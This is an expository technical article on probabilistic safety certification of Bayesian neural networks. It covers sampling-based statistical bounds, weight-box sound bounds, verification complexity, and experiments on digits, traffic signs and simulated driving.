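# Probabilistic safety certification of Bayesian neural networks

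## Bayesian neural networks and two questions about their safety

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights are random variables, with a distribution learned from data. It therefore gives a spread of outputs for each input, whereas an ordinary network, with fixed weights, gives only one. A wide spread is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Engineers want that signal in areas such as aircraft collision avoidance or medical imaging, where a confident mistake can cause serious harm.

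A change to the input that is too small for a person to notice can flip the output of either an ordinary or a Bayesian neural network. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Certifying an ordinary network means proving that no input in a given set leads to an unacceptable output. A Bayesian neural network is a learned distribution over networks, so there is no single network to check. Probabilistic safety certification instead aims to prove bounds on the probability that a network drawn from that distribution would pass the check.

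### From one network to a distribution over networks

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We collect all the weights and biases into one vector w, which may have millions of entries, and write f_w(x) for the network's output on input x. In a classifier, the output has one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

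Ordinary training searches for one good w. Bayesian learning starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weight vectors chosen before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how probable the training data D would be if w were the right weights. For a classifier, it is the product, over the training examples, of the softmax probabilities of the correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

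p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Weight vectors that fit the data and were plausible beforehand get the most probability. A prediction for a new input x then averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, likened this average to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. The decision also comes from the average. A classifier picks the class with the highest averaged probability, which is the best choice if all wrong classes are equally bad. In regression, where the output is a number or a vector of numbers, the decision is the mean output, which minimizes expected squared error.

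Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of any practical size. Work on certification mostly relies on two approximations, and the form of their results is what matters here.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Blundell and colleagues' version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, twice as many numbers as in an ordinary network. The result is an explicit formula, q(w), for the approximate posterior. Because the weights are independent, the probability that all the weights fall in their respective intervals is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities.

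Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its positions. These positions form a finite list of weight vectors w_1, …, w_M, and an average over the list approximates an average over the posterior. HMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape and becomes exact in the limit of an infinitely long run, but a good approximation can still take a very long time. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the computation over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offered HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and did not suggest using it in practice.

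Izmailov and colleagues found that a deep ensemble, which is several ordinary networks trained separately, came closer to HMC's predictions than standard variational inference did. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) likewise concludes that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the reference posterior. This affects how to interpret every number in the field, because a certificate is a theorem about q(w). If q(w) is a poor approximation, the theorem remains true, but it is about a different distribution from the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. From here on, "posterior" means the approximation q(w), whichever method produced it.

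### What a specification demands

A specification is a pair (T, S): a set T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. A network satisfies it if every input in T gives an output in S. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe S by linear constraints on the output y,

S = { y : C y + d ≥ 0 },

where each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, is one constraint. Their first example is a regression on noisy data around the curve y = x³. T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 and S the interval from −5 to 5, so the two constraints are y + 5 ≥ 0 and −y + 5 ≥ 0.

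The usual requirement for an image classifier has the same form. For an image x* that the network should assign to class c, T contains every image in which each pixel value differs from that of x* by at most ε. This set is an ε-ball in the maximum norm, which is a box with one interval [x*_i − ε, x*_i + ε] per pixel value. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) used ε = 2/255 in a test on traffic signs, which lets each value change by up to two of the 256 levels in a standard image file. If a different norm makes the ball round, one can put a box around it. A proof for the box also covers the ball, but a failed proof for the box leaves the ball undecided.

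"The class stays the same" means that the score of c is at least as high as that of every rival c′. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the constraint for each rival as a row with a 1 in position c, a −1 in position c′ and zeros everywhere else. With three classes and the first correct, C has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and d is zero. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so constraints on the raw scores are enough. A small negative entry in d rules out ties.

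### One fixed network is already hard to check

For fixed weights w, deciding whether some input in T has an output outside S is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Papers on Bayesian neural networks commonly describe the complementary problem, deciding whether f_w maps all of T into S, as NP-complete, which is not strictly correct. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the original NP-completeness proof and gave a repaired one in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

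The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix which units do which, the network is a linear function on the inputs that match that choice, and we can quickly check those inputs for a violation by solving a linear program. But k units allow up to 2^k choices. Sälzer and Lange showed that the search remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

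Proving that all inputs are safe is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved this in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* for two-layer networks with one output and for every input set that contains an open region, so a smaller or simpler T does not remove the difficulty. A low input dimension helps only to a limited extent, because brute-force enumeration is basically optimal in how its running time grows with the input dimension, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

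In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studied networks whose weights and biases all receive independent Gaussian noise. Drawing weights from a Gaussian q(w) adds roughly this kind of noise to the posterior mean. He proved that no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This result concerns the worst starting network, and typical trained networks may well be easier to verify.

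A proof about a Bayesian neural network often has to cover a whole range of weights at once. When the weights vary as well as the inputs, the network multiplies unknowns by other unknowns rather than by known numbers, so the constraints become polynomial. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that searching for a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if every unit computes the identity, which makes the fixed-weight problem easy, and even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow interval. Batten and colleagues say these polynomial terms are why exact solvers for ordinary networks, which use mixed-integer linear programming, cannot be applied directly to Bayesian ones.

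### Two meanings of "safe"

Probabilistic safety is the posterior probability that one sampled network satisfies the specification:

P_safe(T, S) = P( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T ), with w drawn from q(w)

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of this kind for unsafe behaviour, the probability that some input in T changes the output by more than a set amount. Wicker and colleagues gave the form above in 2020. P_safe is the share of networks, weighted by the posterior, that comply with the specification, or equivalently the posterior probability of the set of safe weight vectors. A user can pick a threshold η, say 0.95, and accept the Bayesian neural network if P_safe is at least η.

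In 2023, Wicker and colleagues considered decision robustness alongside probabilistic safety. Decision robustness holds if, for every x in T, the decision made from the averaged prediction lies in S. It is a yes-or-no property, but proving it requires bounds on the average, which need their own methods.

A small example shows how P_safe can stay the same while the robustness of the decision changes. Let T be the interval from 0 to 1, let S contain all outputs up to 1, and let the posterior consist of three equally likely networks that compute 0, 0.4x and 2x. The first two satisfy the specification, but the third violates it when x exceeds 0.5, so P_safe is 2/3. The average of the three is 0.8x, which is at most 0.8, so the decision is robust. If the third network computes 5x instead, P_safe is still 2/3, but the average is 1.8x and the decision fails for every x above about 0.56. The size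 of a network's violation affects the average but not P_safe.

If P_safe is 1, the decision is also robust, because linear constraints that hold for every network also hold for the mean output, and a class that leads in every network leads in the average. A P_safe below 1 gives a weaker guarantee. Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an inequality for outputs that can never be negative, such as class probabilities: if S requires an output above a, the average output is at least a · P_safe everywhere in T. For example, if 90% of the networks give the correct class a probability above 0.8 on all of T, the averaged probability is at least 0.72.

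The right notion of safety depends on how the system uses the posterior. Blundell and colleagues describe an agent that explores by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one weight vector and acts on it. P_safe is the relevant number for that agent because a bad draw leads directly to a bad action. For a classifier that averages many draws before it answers, the right notion is decision robustness.

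### Why "for every input" stands inside the probability

The order of the words in the definition of P_safe is easy to pass over, and it matters a great deal. Think of an adversary who sees which network came out of the draw and only then picks an input. A different input may defeat each network. Had the adversary been forced to commit to one input before the draw, the task would have been harder, and the Bayesian neural network would have looked safer. Hence

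P_safe(T, S) ≤ min over x in T of P( f_w(x) ∈ S ).

The proof is one line. A network that is safe on all of T is safe at any particular x, so the first event can never be more probable than the second. (Where no minimum exists, the greatest lower bound takes its place.)

The gap can be arbitrarily wide. With T and S as before, suppose there are three equally likely networks, each of which outputs zero except for a narrow spike of height 2, located at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. At least two of the three networks are safe at any input, so the right-hand side is 2/3. Every network fails somewhere, so P_safe is 0. Their average output never exceeds 2/3, and the decision is robust. Checking uncertainty one input at a time, however thoroughly, therefore cannot establish a lower bound on P_safe.

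In this definition, only the weights are random. T is a set with no distribution over its members, so an input that would almost never occur counts as much as any other. A P_safe of 0.99 therefore means that 99% of the networks, by posterior probability, are safe on the whole of T, not that each network is safe on 99% of the inputs. The two are easy to confuse because "probabilistic verification" often refers to the reverse arrangement, in which the weights are fixed and the input is random, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That arrangement suits sensor noise and similar disturbances. Cardelli and colleagues argue that it may not suit safety-critical uses, because adversarial examples often take up a negligible part of the input space, and the probability that a random input is safe can be close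 to 1 even when they exist.

Computing P_safe exactly would require solving an NP-hard problem for every weight vector and then integrating over all of them, so researchers compute bounds instead. There are two kinds. A statistical bound is estimated from a sample of networks and may be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses in advance. A sound bound holds with certainty for the stated posterior.

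## 2018–2019: Estimating the probability by sampling networks

The first certified bounds of this kind were for a simpler Bayesian model, the Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Exact formulas give its mean and variance after training. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that the output somewhere in T falls more than a chosen amount below the output at a test point x*. The bound is exp(−η²/2ξ), where ξ is the largest variance, over x in T, of the difference between the outputs at x and x*, and η is the chosen amount minus both the largest change in the mean and an upper limit on the expected maximum of the random part. The bound applies only if η is positive. It involves no sampling, so it holds with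 certainty for that Gaussian process.

The 2018 paper extended this result to neural networks by using the known fact that a fully connected network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, and a year later Cardelli and colleagues wrote that the method is only approximate for Bayesian neural networks, with an error that nobody can compute. An upper bound with an unknown error cannot certify an actual network, so they turned to sampling.

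### Counting the networks that pass

A draw from the posterior is an ordinary network with fixed weights, and tools for checking such networks already existed. The method is to draw n networks independently, test each against the specification and report the share that pass, p̂. Each network passes with probability P_safe, so p̂ estimates P_safe just as the share of heads in repeated tosses estimates a coin's bias.

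Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, trace the standard error limit to a 1959 result by Okamoto:

P( |p̂ − P_safe| ≥ θ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²)

Here θ is the error that the user will tolerate. If the right-hand side is to be at most δ, the accepted chance of a worse error, the sample size must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2θ²).

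For θ = δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 networks are enough. The number of weights does not appear in the formula because each sampled network counts as one pass or one fail, whatever its size. Size affects only how much computation each test takes.

The required sample size grows much faster when the error margin θ shrinks than when the failure probability δ does. Halving θ to 0.025 raises the sample to 2,952 networks. Keeping θ at 0.05 and cutting δ to one in a billion raises it only to 4,284.

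Cardelli and colleagues use two measures that differ slightly from P_safe. The first is the probability of a large change in output. The change is measured from each network's own class probabilities at x*, so each network has its own acceptable set instead of a common S. The second is the probability that some input in T changes the class label, where the label is drawn at random from the predicted class probabilities. An image with two almost equally probable classes therefore counts as unsafe much of the time, even if perturbing it has little effect. The counting argument applies to P_safe and to both of these measures, with a different test for each.

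### Stopping early

Each draw can require an expensive verification, so Cardelli and colleagues wanted fewer of them. The formula above allows for the worst case, a probability near 1/2. A sharper bound by Massart needs far fewer draws when the probability is close to 0 or 1, but it depends on the very probability that one is trying to estimate. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, solved this with a running confidence interval, and Cardelli and colleagues adopted their scheme. After every test, the algorithm

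1. computes an interval [a, b] that should contain the unknown probability with confidence 1 − α, where α is smaller than δ;
2. puts the end of the interval nearer to 1/2, the least favourable value, into Massart's bound to get a required sample size;
3. stops if it has already drawn that many networks, or as many as the fixed formula demands.

If the whole interval lies above 1/2, the required size is

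n > (2/(9θ²)) · ln(2/(δ − α)) · (3(1 − a) + θ)(3a + θ).

Cardelli and colleagues used θ = δ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, for which the fixed formula requires 292 networks. The sequential rule requires at most 181 once a reaches 0.9, and at most 171 once b falls to 0.1. If every network gives the same result and the interval is exact binomial, the rule stops after about 97 networks.

The argument for this rule has a gap, because Massart's bound and the interval each hold for a number of draws chosen in advance. A procedure that checks the results after every draw and stops once they seem good enough has many chances to stop when they are misleading. Budde and colleagues therefore class such rules as unsound in general, but they accept a two-step version in which a first batch gives the interval and the interval fixes the size of the second batch. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model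 Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found the same flaw in most earlier work on their own problem, estimating the behaviour of systems with unknown transition probabilities. They showed that, in the worst case, an unlucky choice of stopping time makes the reported interval miss the true value with probability one.

The problem probably does little practical harm to the rule that Cardelli and colleagues used. Jegourel and colleagues ran the rule 200 times at each of seven true probabilities with δ = 0.05. With exact intervals, at least 99% of the estimates at each probability were within θ of the true value, above the 95% target. With the textbook normal-approximation interval, the figure fell to 92.5% in one case. Anyone who needs a proof can fix the sample size in advance and use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which Budde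 and colleagues recommend. For θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 9,701 draws, compared with 18,445 by the formula above.

### What a pass means

Sampling estimates how often networks pass a test, so the relation between p̂ and P_safe depends on the test. A complete verifier always decides correctly whether a fixed network satisfies the specification, so p̂ estimates P_safe itself. An incomplete verifier passes only safe networks but may fail to prove that some of them are safe, so p̂ minus the error margin is a statistical lower bound on P_safe. An attack searches for a bad input and proves a network unsafe if it finds one, but it can miss bad inputs. The share of networks that survive an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on P_safe, and even a survival rate of 100% does not show that any of the networks is safe.

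One can run both kinds of test on the same sample. Suppose that, out of 738 networks, an incomplete verifier proves 600 safe, an attack breaks 80, and 58 remain undecided. The share proven safe is 0.813, and the share the attack did not break is 0.892. With an error margin of 0.05 on each side, P_safe lies between 0.763 and 0.942 with at least 95% confidence. More sampling would shrink the margins, but only a better verifier or a better attack can close the gap between the two shares.

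Cardelli and colleagues used a verifier in some experiments and attacks in others, so the two sets of results mean different things. For the verifier experiments, they trained a network with 512 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The verifier could not handle changes to a whole image, so they allowed changes only to one small patch. They compared posteriors from HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which draws a network by switching off random units. As the allowed perturbation grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually for HMC and variational inference. For dropout, it fell abruptly from 1 to 0 because the sampled networks nearly all passed or nearly all failed together. The three methods had similar accuracy. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty about the weights.

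The attack experiments covered 50 test images from the full digit set and a two-class traffic-sign problem. The traffic-sign network had about 4.3 million weights. Each attack followed the gradient of the sampled network, so it was specific to that network. On digits, weak attacks mostly failed against dropout, but HMC was more robust against strong ones. HMC was also the most robust on traffic signs, though somewhat less accurate. These figures are survival rates against two particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

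Estimating the robustness of one image took 120 seconds on average. Each estimate has a 7.5% chance of being off by more than 0.075, so as many as three or four of the 50 digit estimates could be expected to exceed that error. A joint guarantee for all 50 would need δ = 0.0015 for each, which would increase the fixed sample from 292 to 640 networks.

### A simulated car

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) applied the fixed-sample formula to a Bayesian neural network that steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The network takes a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from a front camera and outputs one of several ranges of steering angle. They estimated two probabilities, neither of which is P_safe(T, S).

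One measure, which they also call "probabilistic safety", is the probability that the car stays within a safe region for a whole drive. The randomness comes from the simulated drives, and the controller always takes the steering range with the highest averaged probability. The other measure is decision confidence, the posterior probability that a sampled network would steer within a small distance of the chosen angle on the current image. They motivate it with the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. If half of the networks steer left and half steer right, the average steers straight into the obstacle. Decision confidence would then be close to zero, and the car could brake.

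In the first experiment, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. It slowed down and alerted the operator when decision confidence fell below 0.7, and it braked and handed over control below 0.6. It also slowed down when mutual information, another measure of uncertainty, was high. In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90 (each estimate had an error margin of 0.05). In familiar conditions, the estimate was 1.00, and the car never called on the operator. The gain came from stopping and calling a person, so it is evidence that the uncertainty signal is useful, but not that the network learned to drive around obstacles in new conditions.

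The second experiment was a turn at a roundabout, with training data from clear noon weather only:

| Posterior | Estimated probability of a safe drive (±0.05) |
|---|---|
| Variational inference, all weathers | 0.91 |
| HMC, all weathers | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain | 0.58 |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed badly in the rain. HMC did worse than variational inference because its wide spread of steering angles made more drives cross the safety boundary. In Cardelli and colleagues' image tests, however, HMC had been the most robust against strong attacks. No posterior is safest for every specification. The margin of 0.05 covers only sampling error within the simulator, and a different mix of weather conditions would give different totals.

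### Sampling methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work handles the stopping problem better by using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so one can check the interval after every draw and stop at any time. Kueffner and colleagues built such sequences into their tool, which needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, used them to decide how many networks to average for a prediction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their rule drew 48.6 networks per image on average and agreed with a 1,000-network average on 99.8% of images. A fixed budget needed 136 networks per image for the same agreement. Denoodt and Hess's guarantee covers the averaged prediction at one input and involves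 no set T. However, a verifier's results are also a sequence of bounded random numbers, so a confidence sequence could replace the questionable step in the 2019 rule.

Other sampling methods bound different quantities. *BaB-prob* (2025) fixes the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the input. It combines branch and bound, which splits a hard check into easier cases, with Monte Carlo estimates, and its confidence exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all test problems. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) covers Bayesian neural networks but changes the predictor by adding noise to the input many times, grouping the outputs into clusters and averaging within each cluster. For every small perturbation, it bounds the probability that the new predictor's output lies in a given region. This is a weaker kind of statement than one about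 P_safe, because it considers each perturbation separately, while P_safe is the probability that the network is safe for all of them at once.

### Is a statistical guarantee enough?

Sampling works with any posterior one can draw from and any test for fixed networks, including complete verifiers. With a complete verifier, the estimate also converges to P_safe from above and below as the sample grows. If the posterior is a list of M weight vectors from HMC, testing all M with such a verifier gives the exact P_safe for that list.

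The guarantee can fail with probability up to δ. With δ = 0.05, a developer who repeats the estimate with fresh random draws until the result looks good will eventually get a wrong certificate, and the certificate will not show how many attempts there were. A sound bound avoids this problem because anyone can recheck the proof. Setting δ to one in a billion largely removes this problem for sampling too, and takes fewer than six times as many tests as δ = 0.05. The remaining risk is then much smaller than the 1% chance of deploying an unsafe network that a user accepts by drawing one at random from a posterior with P_safe = 0.99.

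A more serious limit is that sampling needs many networks to distinguish probabilities near 1. If P_safe equals p, all n sampled networks pass with probability pⁿ, so 738 passes out of 738 rule out values below about 0.996 with 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one network in a million is unsafe would take about three million consecutive passes, each requiring a verification that may be NP-hard. A sound method is not limited by sample size, because one proof can cover a region of weights that contains infinitely many networks. Its result is useful only if the certified regions hold most of the posterior probability. The certified weight boxes of 2020 were the first attempt to find such regions.

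## 2020: Bounding the probability with boxes of safe weights

Under a continuous posterior, any single weight vector has probability zero, so testing networks one at a time can't give a sound bound, however many pass. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues instead certified whole regions of weights, whose posterior probability counts in full towards P_safe.

### From safe networks to a set of weights

For a given specification, let H be the set of all safe weight vectors:

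H = { w : f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T }

P_safe is the posterior probability of this set:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw.

This restates the definition in terms of the weights, for which variational inference gives an explicit formula, q(w). The remaining difficulty is H. Nobody can compute its shape for a network of practical size, and it may have curved boundaries and several separate pieces. But any subset of H gives a lower bound, because its posterior probability, which we call its mass, is at most P_safe.

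Wicker and colleagues build the subset out of weight boxes, which have two advantages. Methods that pass ranges of numbers through a network accept a box as input, and the mass of a box is easy to compute when the weights are independent Gaussians. If weight j has mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, the box R with intervals [l_j, u_j] has mass

P(R) = ∏_j ½ [ erf((u_j − μ_j)/(σ_j√2)) − erf((l_j − μ_j)/(σ_j√2)) ].

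Here erf is the error function, which standard software uses to compute areas under a Gaussian curve. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its interval. An interval that extends one standard deviation on each side of the mean gives a factor of 0.683, so a box with two such weights has mass 0.466. The masses of non-overlapping boxes add up.

### The algorithm

The 2020 algorithm repeats four steps N times:

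1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it, with the interval from w′_j − λσ_j to w′_j + λσ_j for each weight.
3. Compute limits on the output that hold for every input in T and every weight vector in the box (the next section explains how).
4. Keep the box if these limits lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.

It then adds up the masses of the kept boxes, with a correction for overlaps.

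The pseudocode multiplies λ by the variance of each weight, but the accompanying code uses the standard deviation, which makes far more sense. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵ for the handwritten-digit networks of 2020, so using the variance would make the boxes about 100,000 times narrower.

Randomness affects only which boxes are checked. The algorithm proves that every box it keeps is safe, so the total is a sound bound whichever weight vectors it draws. A developer can therefore rerun it with other random seeds and half-widths and report the best result, or pool the boxes from all the runs. The bound is sound only if the masses are added up correctly, and the figures that Wicker and colleagues first published were too high because of a coding error in that step.

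A discarded box may still contain safe networks. It may have a few unsafe vectors among many safe ones, or the limits from step 3 may be too loose to prove the box safe. Wide boxes hold more mass but fail more often, so the user has to find a good λ by trial.

In two of the aircraft collision-avoidance tests, T consisted of three separate input boxes. Wicker and colleagues bounded P_safe for each one and combined the results with the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. If each of the three bounds is 0.99, the combined bound is 0.97. Keeping only the weight boxes that pass for all three input boxes would avoid this loss, but it would discard more weight boxes.

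### An example with two weights

Batten and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two weights and no biases:

f_w(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x))

Both weights are independent and standard normal. Let T be the interval from 0 to 1 and S the set of outputs up to 1. (Batten and colleagues use only the input x = 1, which gives the same safe set.)

If w₁ is zero or negative, the inner unit outputs zero for every x in T, and so does the network. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is not, the outer unit outputs zero. If both are positive, the output is w₁w₂x, which is largest at x = 1. H therefore contains every weight vector except those with two positive weights whose product exceeds 1. When w₁ has the positive value a, the network fails if w₂ is above 1/a. Averaging over a gives the exact answer,

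P_safe = 1 − ∫₀^∞ φ(a) [1 − Φ(1/a)] da ≈ 1 − 0.052 = 0.948,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

The obvious first box is [−1, 1]², centred on the mean. It passes, because its largest output is 1 × 1 = 1, and it has mass 0.466. A larger square around the mean would fail at its upper right corner, so a single box of this shape certifies less than half of the true value. Rectangles that follow the shape of H do much better:

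| Region of weights | Largest output | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| w₁ > 0 and w₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| [0, 1] × [0, 1] | 1 | 0.117 |
| [0, 0.5] × [1, 2] and its mirror image | 1 | 0.052 |
| Total | | 0.919 |

The first two regions extend to infinity, but cutting them off at five standard deviations loses less than a millionth of the mass. The regions meet only along edges, which have no mass, so their masses add. The missing 0.029 lies between the rectangles and the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Four more boxes, [0.5, 2/3] × [1, 1.5], [0, 1/3] × [2, 3] and their mirror images, bring the total to 0.934, and each further box fills a smaller gap.

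These rectangles are easy to choose if you already know H, but the algorithm has to search for them without knowing it. Suppose λ is 1 and the first three draws are (−0.5, 0.8), (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.6).

- The box around (−0.5, 0.8) is [−1.5, 0.5] × [−0.2, 1.8]. Its largest output is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so it passes, with mass 0.3394.
- The box around (0.9, 0.4) is [−0.1, 1.9] × [−0.6, 1.4]. It fails, because its upper right corner gives 2.66. The sampled network itself is safe, with a largest output of 0.36, but it adds nothing to the bound.
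- The box around (−0.8, −0.6) is [−1.8, 0.2] × [−1.6, 0.4]. It passes easily, with mass 0.3263.

The masses of the two kept boxes sum to 0.6657, but the boxes overlap in the rectangle [−1.5, 0.2] × [−0.2, 0.4], which has mass 0.1203. Counting the overlap only once gives a certified bound of about 0.545.

### Overlapping boxes

The 2020 paper deals with overlaps by merging the boxes one dimension at a time, but gives little detail. The union of two overlapping boxes is rarely a box. In the example, [0, 0.5] × [0, 2] and [0, 2] × [0, 0.5] are both safe, but the smallest box around them is [0, 2]², which contains the vector (2, 2) with an output of 4. A merge that filled in that corner would count unsafe networks as safe. A correct merge has to split the union into non-overlapping boxes, and with many weights and overlaps the number of boxes becomes very large.

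In 2023, Wicker and colleagues replaced merging with a correction to the sum. The region that several boxes have in common is always a box (or empty), so the product formula gives its mass. Let S₁ be the sum of all the masses, S₂ the sum of the masses shared by each pair of boxes, S₃ the same for each set of three, and so on. The exact mass of the combined region is then

S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − S₄ + …

With M boxes this has 2^M − 1 terms. Bonferroni's inequalities allow one to stop early: a sum that ends on a subtracted term is never too high, and one that ends on an added term is never too low. The simplest sound choice for a lower bound is therefore S₁ − S₂. (The formula in the 2023 paper has all the signs reversed, and taken literally it can give a "lower bound" above the true mass.)

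The bound S₁ − S₂ is exact for two boxes but can be very loose when many boxes overlap heavily. For example, five copies of a box with mass 0.3 give S₁ = 1.5 and S₂ = 3, so the bound is −1.5, although the region has mass 0.3. Dropping boxes can then raise the bound, which remains valid because the boxes that are left are still safe. Computing S₂ can also take a lot of computation when there are many pairs. The 2020 collision-avoidance tests drew up to 10,500 vectors for one specification, which would mean 55 million pairs if every box passed.

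The simplest remedy is to reject any new box that overlaps one already kept. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei et al., 2026) does this and keeps at most eight boxes per specification. This loses some coverage, but the boxes' probability masses can be added without correcting for overlap.

### How wide the boxes have to be

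In two dimensions, a few boxes cover most of the posterior. Each additional weight multiplies a box's mass by another factor below 1, and Batten and colleagues point out that the mass shrinks exponentially for a fixed half-width. With λ = 3 and 1,000 weights, even a box centered on the mean, the best position, holds only 0.9973^1000 ≈ 0.067 of the posterior mass.

Boxes centred on sampled weight vectors hold far less probability. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so the chance that a new draw lands within 3σ of a sampled centre is 0.966, compared with 0.9973 for landing within 3σ of the mean. With 1,000 weights, the average mass of such a box is about 10⁻¹⁵, so even ten thousand of them would together hold almost no probability.

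At a fixed half-width, N has to grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons to maintain a given accuracy, as Batten and colleagues argue. Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the growth is quadratic. With λ = 2.5, the fraction of the posterior probability in any box is at most 0.9876 to the power of the number of weights. Covering half of the posterior therefore requires more than 130,000 boxes for 1,000 weights and more than 35 billion for 2,000.

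Widening the boxes is much more effective than adding more. The table gives the half-width, in standard deviations, at which a single box holds half of the posterior mass. For sampled centres, it gives the half-width at which a box holds half of the mass on average.

| Number of weights | Box around the mean | Box around a sampled vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
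| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The required width grows slowly, so a large network does not rule out a useful bound. But the whole box has to pass the safety check, even when all the weights take their worst values at the same time. Whether it passes depends mainly on how narrow the posterior is and how tight the limits on the output are.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested half-widths λ from 3 to 7 standard deviations on small image classifiers. The smallest classifier has about 51,000 weights if it takes standard 28-by-28-pixel images. At that size, a box with λ = 7 around a sampled vector holds about 96% of the posterior on average. A second box that wide would almost certainly overlap the first, so rejecting overlapping boxes loses little. Boxes this wide could pass the safety check because they had set every standard deviation to 10⁻⁵ after training, so each weight moves by at most 0.00007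 from the centre of the box. Such a narrow posterior makes the Bayesian neural network almost a single fixed network. They describe the experiment as a study of the certificates and not of realistic uncertainty.

Even if one wide box around the mean is the most efficient choice, sampling centres can help because the network at the mean may be unsafe, or so close to the boundary of H that only a tiny box around it passes. Sampling can also find separate pieces of H. For a large network with independent Gaussian weights, however, sampled centres help only if the boxes around them are wide enough to hold some probability mass.

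### Correlated weights and HMC

The product formula requires independent weights. If the posterior is a Gaussian with full covariance, or is not Gaussian, a certified box is still safe because the check in step 3 does not involve the posterior, but the box's mass is harder to compute. The 2020 paper proposes to estimate it by Monte Carlo, drawing weight vectors from the posterior and counting how many fall in a kept box.

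This makes the result a statistical bound, but tightening it takes little computation. Each extra draw only requires testing whether a weight vector lies in a box, whereas the 2019 method verifies a network for every draw. By the formula in the previous section, a million draws keep the error below 0.0033, with a failure probability of one in a billion.

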